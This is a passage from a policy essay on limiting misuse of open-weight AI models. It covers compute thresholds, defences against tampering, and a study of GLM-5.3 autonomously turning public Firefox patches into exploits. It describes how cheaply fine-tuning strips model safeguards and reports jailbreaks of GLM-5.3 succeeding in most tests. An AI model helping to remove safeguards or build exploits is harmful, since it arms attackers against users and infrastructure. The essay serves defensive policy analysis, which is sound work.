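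as much computing as Moonshot had used. The total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also above the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 itself is below that level.

Under the rule, a company that neither knows nor can estimate how much computing went into the original model must use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, would apply to a model like Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic risk. This is nearly 60 times lower than the threshold calculated from Epoch AI's estimate.

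### How much computing dangerous post-training needs

Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights), the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 buys 25 GPU-hours, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold for Kimi K2.5.

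Adding a skill costs more, but it can still be cheap if a stronger model supplies the examples. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models gives a sense of the scale, since training of that kind needs about 4 billion tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters at a time. With the usual 6 calculations per active parameter for each token, training it on that many tokens would take

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

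or a little over 500 GPU-hours. The EU's line is about 2,500 times higher. This leaves out the cost of generating the examples. And DeepSeek's smaller models learned mathematics, so the calculation doesn't prove that anyone could teach hacking as cheaply.

Improving a model by reinforcement learning, as Z.ai did, is likely to cost far more, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Z.ai's model card gives no figure for the computing used to develop GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the company used more than a third of what GLM-5.2 needed. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed a budget roughly equal to the cost of reaching the EU's threshold for Kimi K2.5, and found little improvement in hacking ability.

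The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. The EU's rule would cover a coding assistant like Composer 2.5 (if Cursor's percentage means what it seems to) and miss someone who stripped the safeguards from a far more dangerous model for the price of a meal. It also permits more unregulated training on models that took more computing to build, which tend to be more capable and so may need less extra training to become dangerous. And because the rule applies to each modification separately, three companies could each add 30% to the computing used to train a model, one after another, without any of them crossing the threshold.

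The Commission wrote the rule to decide who has to document a model, and one third is a sensible threshold for that. Lowering it would not make it a good safety rule, because a threshold low enough to catch someone removing safeguards would also catch nearly every student project. A better approach would use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who must run tests, and the results of those tests to decide who must stop. Based on Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures, GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious candidate for closer examination.

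### Making released weights harder to misuse

Since nobody can police private fine-tuning, developers could instead try to publish models that are hard to adapt for harmful uses. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to resist later tampering.

Filtering the training data has produced more encouraging results. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover, so the attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) built a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological threats, and the protection withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious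 fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

The filter did remove many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Other attempts have worked less well. For example, halving some biology datasets made little difference to gpt-oss. Together, the studies suggest that the effects of filtering last when it removes material on a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. A developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

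The most serious known failure is that users can supply the missing information themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered model a textbook or scientific paper, it could answer questions about biological threats effectively. A model without this knowledge might still be worse at finding the right paper, as a novice is worse at searching than an expert. That would be a real obstacle for an attacker, but according to the review, there is no known direct test of this in large models.

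Filtering pretraining data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove much of the virology from the data and still train a good programming assistant, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and defend it. In addition, GLM-5.3's hacking gains came from post-training, which a pretraining filter would not have affected.

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that may already contain dangerous knowledge and tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards. Others disrupt the model's internal representations of a dangerous subject.

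These defences have a poor record against outside attackers. Ordinary safety training can typically be undone within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. Researchers who propose a stronger defence often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack these stronger defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to the review. One step can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Tse and colleagues cite work that used as few as ten training examples to break leading "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget a subject. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

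The results are disappointing partly because researchers usually train a model against a narrow set of attacks, and real attackers can try others. A developer's claim that a model is tamper-resistant is therefore weak evidence until an independent team has tried to break the model's safeguards. Few developers have published even their own attempts. According to the review, as of early 2026 gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have any reported tests of malicious fine-tuning before release. Such tests become more important as models grow, because removing the safeguards from a larger model adds more dangerous ability.

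More ambitious designs are far from practical. In one, the developer confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during pretraining, then leaves those parts out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. In another, the developer would publish the model in encrypted form, so that people could run it only with the developer's help. Current systems for this handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has more than 700 billion.

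None of these methods can change weights that people already have. An attacker who wants help with biology can ignore a filtered model from 2027 and use an unfiltered one from 2026, if the older model is good enough. Filtering will therefore achieve most for abilities that public models don't yet have. Filtering also has to begin before pretraining, so a regulator who waits until a finished model crosses a threshold will be too late to require it for that model.

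## Limiting harm from copies that cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, the remaining way to limit the harm is to make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging when they succeed. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation: reducing the expected harm from an ability, given how far it has already spread. They argue that controlling which systems people build and share becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

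### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

Toner expects every such buffer to end, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. As an invented example, suppose it costs $90 million today to train a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Training a model with the same ability would cost $30 million after one year, $10 million after two and about $1.1 million after four. Even an agreement that stopped every current developer from publishing weights would therefore get harder to maintain each year, as more groups could afford to train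 such a model.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons have been easier to control partly because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

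For hacking, the buffer has recently lasted about as long as the lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months. The buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 lasted about five months. That is very short by the software industry's standards, since developers have usually had 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the details become public. If a defender took two months to find a flaw and the developer took the full 90 days to fix it, a five-month buffer would be nearly over before anyone could install the update.

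Before the buffer ends, the makers of widely used software have to find the flaws that the new model can find, fix them, and get the fixes onto users' machines. Likely targets, such as hospitals and power companies, have to limit how far an intruder can get and practise recovering from an attack. They can start immediately, because only the search for flaws needs the new model. Toner's suggestions for biology include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and preparing to scale up vaccine production. These measures can take years, so starting only when a closed model crosses the threshold would be too late.

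Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create them. Open-weight models have probably passed that point since, so the buffer may be over.

A buffer can also end sooner than the lag suggests. Toner warned that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 was nearly an example of this.

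### How quickly GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox

Publishing a fix for a security flaw can reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, and security fixes appear there before users receive them in an update. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report, explains that Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. Someone who reads the code closely can still work out what was wrong and attack users who don't have the update yet. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

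In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap by itself. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave the model the browser, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked without help for up to 48 hours, choosing which flaws to pursue and how to combine them.

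The goal was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. A victim only had to load the page. A real attacker could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. That is roughly $17,000 or more for each of the six versions, which a criminal group could afford. A group that continued its attacks would pay the setup cost only once.

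Three of the six versions were minor updates to the other three, so the successes were probably not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. That is somewhat reassuring, although Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Moonshot published one candidate for such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a few days later.

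The study makes no claim about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall. It does show that developers can no longer assume that a published fix will stay obscure for a week. The time during which users are exposed is roughly

exposure = time from publishing the fix to installing it − time needed to build the attack.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a user installs a fix seven days after it becomes public, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack has five days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. If the user installs the fix after two days, the slower attacker has no time left, but the faster one still has a day and a half.

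Faster releases are therefore useful but not enough. Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. But once the update is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, whose source code is private. Users then need the update within hours, which in practice means installing it automatically. Organisations that test every update for weeks before installing it now take a much larger risk than they did a year ago.

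### What early access has fixed

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, instead of selling Mythos Preview to everyone, it gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The update gave no total for the flaws that all the partners had fixed.

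Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that the 90-day period had only just begun and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it also said that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

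Anthropic's later counts need some care because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the count at each stage for November 2. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them, and 6,009 of those were real. The company's public ledger listed 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed.

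*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, calls it damning that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since its previous update while the models had proposed nearly 12,000 more flaws. However, the ledger is probably missing many fixes. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck's own researcher Garrity, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202. By the end of November, another Anthropic tally had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

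The backlog of unpatched flaws is still growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities and 97 patches in May. By November there were 5,087 disclosed flaws and 629 patches. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Some of that backlog matters less than it appears to. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. The number may be low because the flaws were unattractive to attackers or because maintainers fixed them in time. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers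 exploit, so it benefits when customers distrust raw counts.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain. More openness about fixes would help answer the objection about trust. As for his doubt about Mythos, its advantage is clearer in tests of building attacks than in tests of finding flaws.

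Early access seems to work well when the organisation that has the model also owns the code and employs people to repair it. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans companies' own code, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's scanning of open-source code had produced fewer than a third as many patches by November, with a stronger model. The main shortage is of people to check and repair code.

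Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company publishes it, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic shortened the deadline because other people are now more likely to find the same flaw. That reasoning is sound, but a shorter deadline doesn't increase the number of maintainers available to fix flaws. Anthropic also says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, which should help more.

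*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access in OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally block security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for hacking research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. On OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, compared with 2% for the general model under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and, since September, requires individual users to have hardware security keys.

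With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found over 400 flaws in one operating system kernel, three critical ones in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. In August it was still working with partners to fix them. The announcement names one completed fix, for a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, but doesn't give the total number of fixes. Daybreak is therefore harder to assess than Glasswing, even though people have complained about Glasswing's figures.

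### Whether a pause should exempt defenders

A pause on releases should usually still allow this kind of access. Otherwise it wastes the time in which defenders have an advantage, as the June shutdown of Mythos 5 did for Glasswing's partners.

The exemption carries risks. An attacker could steal an approved account, and a model with fewer restrictions could do damage by itself. If the developer paused because it couldn't control the model, giving that model to hundreds of companies would defeat the purpose of the pause. In that case, it would be better for the developer to run the model in an isolated environment and share only the flaws it finds and the patches it proposes. An exemption from a pause on releases also shouldn't permit further training, since defenders can do a lot with the existing model.

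The regulator should judge the exemption by how many flaws are fixed. It could require each participating developer to report monthly the number of flaws it has found, the number that maintainers have confirmed, the number they have fixed and the number of users who have the fix. It could also require the developer to pay for maintainers' time in proportion to the reports it sends them. Without such conditions, early access could leave thousands of known flaws unfixed in private databases while attackers' models improve.

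Access should also reach beyond the largest software companies. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access. Anthropic has also opened a free scanning service to open-source maintainers who ask for it, but EconoTimes notes that no person checks the service's reports before they are sent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Unchecked reports may therefore give a small project more work than help.

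### Controls on people who use public models

Governments can still influence how people obtain and run a public model. In the table, an "inference provider" is a company that runs a model on its own machines and charges customers to use it.

| Control | Users it reaches | Users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites remove or restrict a model | Casual users and law-abiding companies | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one on another site |
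| Cloud companies check who rents many chips | Groups that run or retrain large models on rented machines | Owners of suitable hardware, and customers of careless or foreign companies |
| Inference providers monitor requests | Anyone who pays a company to run the model | Anyone who runs it privately, and attackers who pass as security researchers |
| DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | People who have to buy synthetic DNA | People who get the material another way |

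Removing a popular model from download sites weeks after its release does little, because many people already have it. Restrictions are more useful against newly modified versions, especially those with the safeguards stripped out, because few people have copies yet.

Inference providers are the most promising place for controls on hacking because they can see what customers ask for, but so far they seem to catch very little. No provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked any of Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker's activity would have looked the same.

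Providers can't rely on the model's own refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A provider could add its own filter, such as Shieldstral. The Next Web describes it as a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against plain-language rules.

A filter that blocked every request to build an attack would also stop people testing their own defences, because they make the same requests as attackers. Providers would have to combine filters with identity checks, as OpenAI does for Daybreak. They could ask for verification only when a customer runs a long, expensive session devoted to building attacks. Ament and colleagues' runs, which lasted up to two days and cost about $1,000, would have been good candidates for such a check.

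An attacker needs only one careless provider, and several providers soon offer a popular open-weight model. Legally requiring all providers in a country to run checks would work better than relying on voluntary ones, though customers could still use providers abroad. Attackers who ran the model themselves would need a lot of hardware, and many would have to rent it from a cloud company that could check who they were. That obstacle will weaken once a similarly capable model fits on a consumer graphics card, because attackers could then run it without a cloud company or inference provider seeing its use.

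Biology offers a more durable control, because a biological attack requires physical materials. Many routes to making a pathogen involve ordering synthetic DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real laboratory. The check works whichever model the customer consulted, and it doesn't weaken as models get smaller. Toner suggests more screening of access to key materials and services, along the lines of the DNA rules in President Biden's AI order. (President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

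Screening should be most effective against the novices the biological thresholds are meant to cover, since they are likely to depend on commercial suppliers. It will do less against a state programme or an expert who can use a laboratory's existing samples. It also has to cover nearly all suppliers, as well as companies that sell machines for making DNA, or attackers will buy from those that don't check. A government worried about open-weight models in biology should probably introduce screening first, because it doesn't require agreement about what the models can do.

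### Hospitals and other slow sectors

The most serious objection to relying on defence is that some organisations can't update their systems fast enough. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner, and can't easily switch the scanner off in the meantime. Weekly browser updates don't solve this problem. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted more attacks on critical infrastructure through known but unpatched flaws. Anthropic accepts that its 30-day limit won't suit some infrastructure software, and will agree separate deadlines with those vendors.

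By late October, so many critical flaws were coming to light that people were calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes reports that emergency cyber teams were strained and takes this as a sign that the system was working. That may be true for the organisations those teams can reach, but a small hospital without a security team is likely to be among the last to get help.

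Many protections don't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic lists three long-standing ones: secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs complete enough to reveal an intruder. Hospitals can also separate medical devices from office computers and keep backups offline. These measures work because a break-in is only the first step of most attacks. Suppose an intruder who has exploited an unpatched flaw needs three more steps to shut a hospital down, each with an 80% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 51% of the time. If better protections cut each chance to 40%, it succeeds about 6% of the time, even with the flaw still unpatched.

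This is a good reply, but hospitals have had the same advice for years and many haven't followed it, usually because they lack money and staff. Governments would have to pay for much of the work and start with the hospitals whose closure would do the most harm.

A writer at Lawfare concludes that governments should focus on tightening cybersecurity, since keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right in the long term, but the writer undervalues delay. If a hospital system needs 18 months to install basic protections and an open model will be able to attack it in six, its patients face a year of extra risk. Pausing closed developers doesn't shorten that year unless it also slows the open ones. Persuading an open-weight developer to hold back its weights for three months would shorten it by three months, provided no one else published an equivalent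 first.
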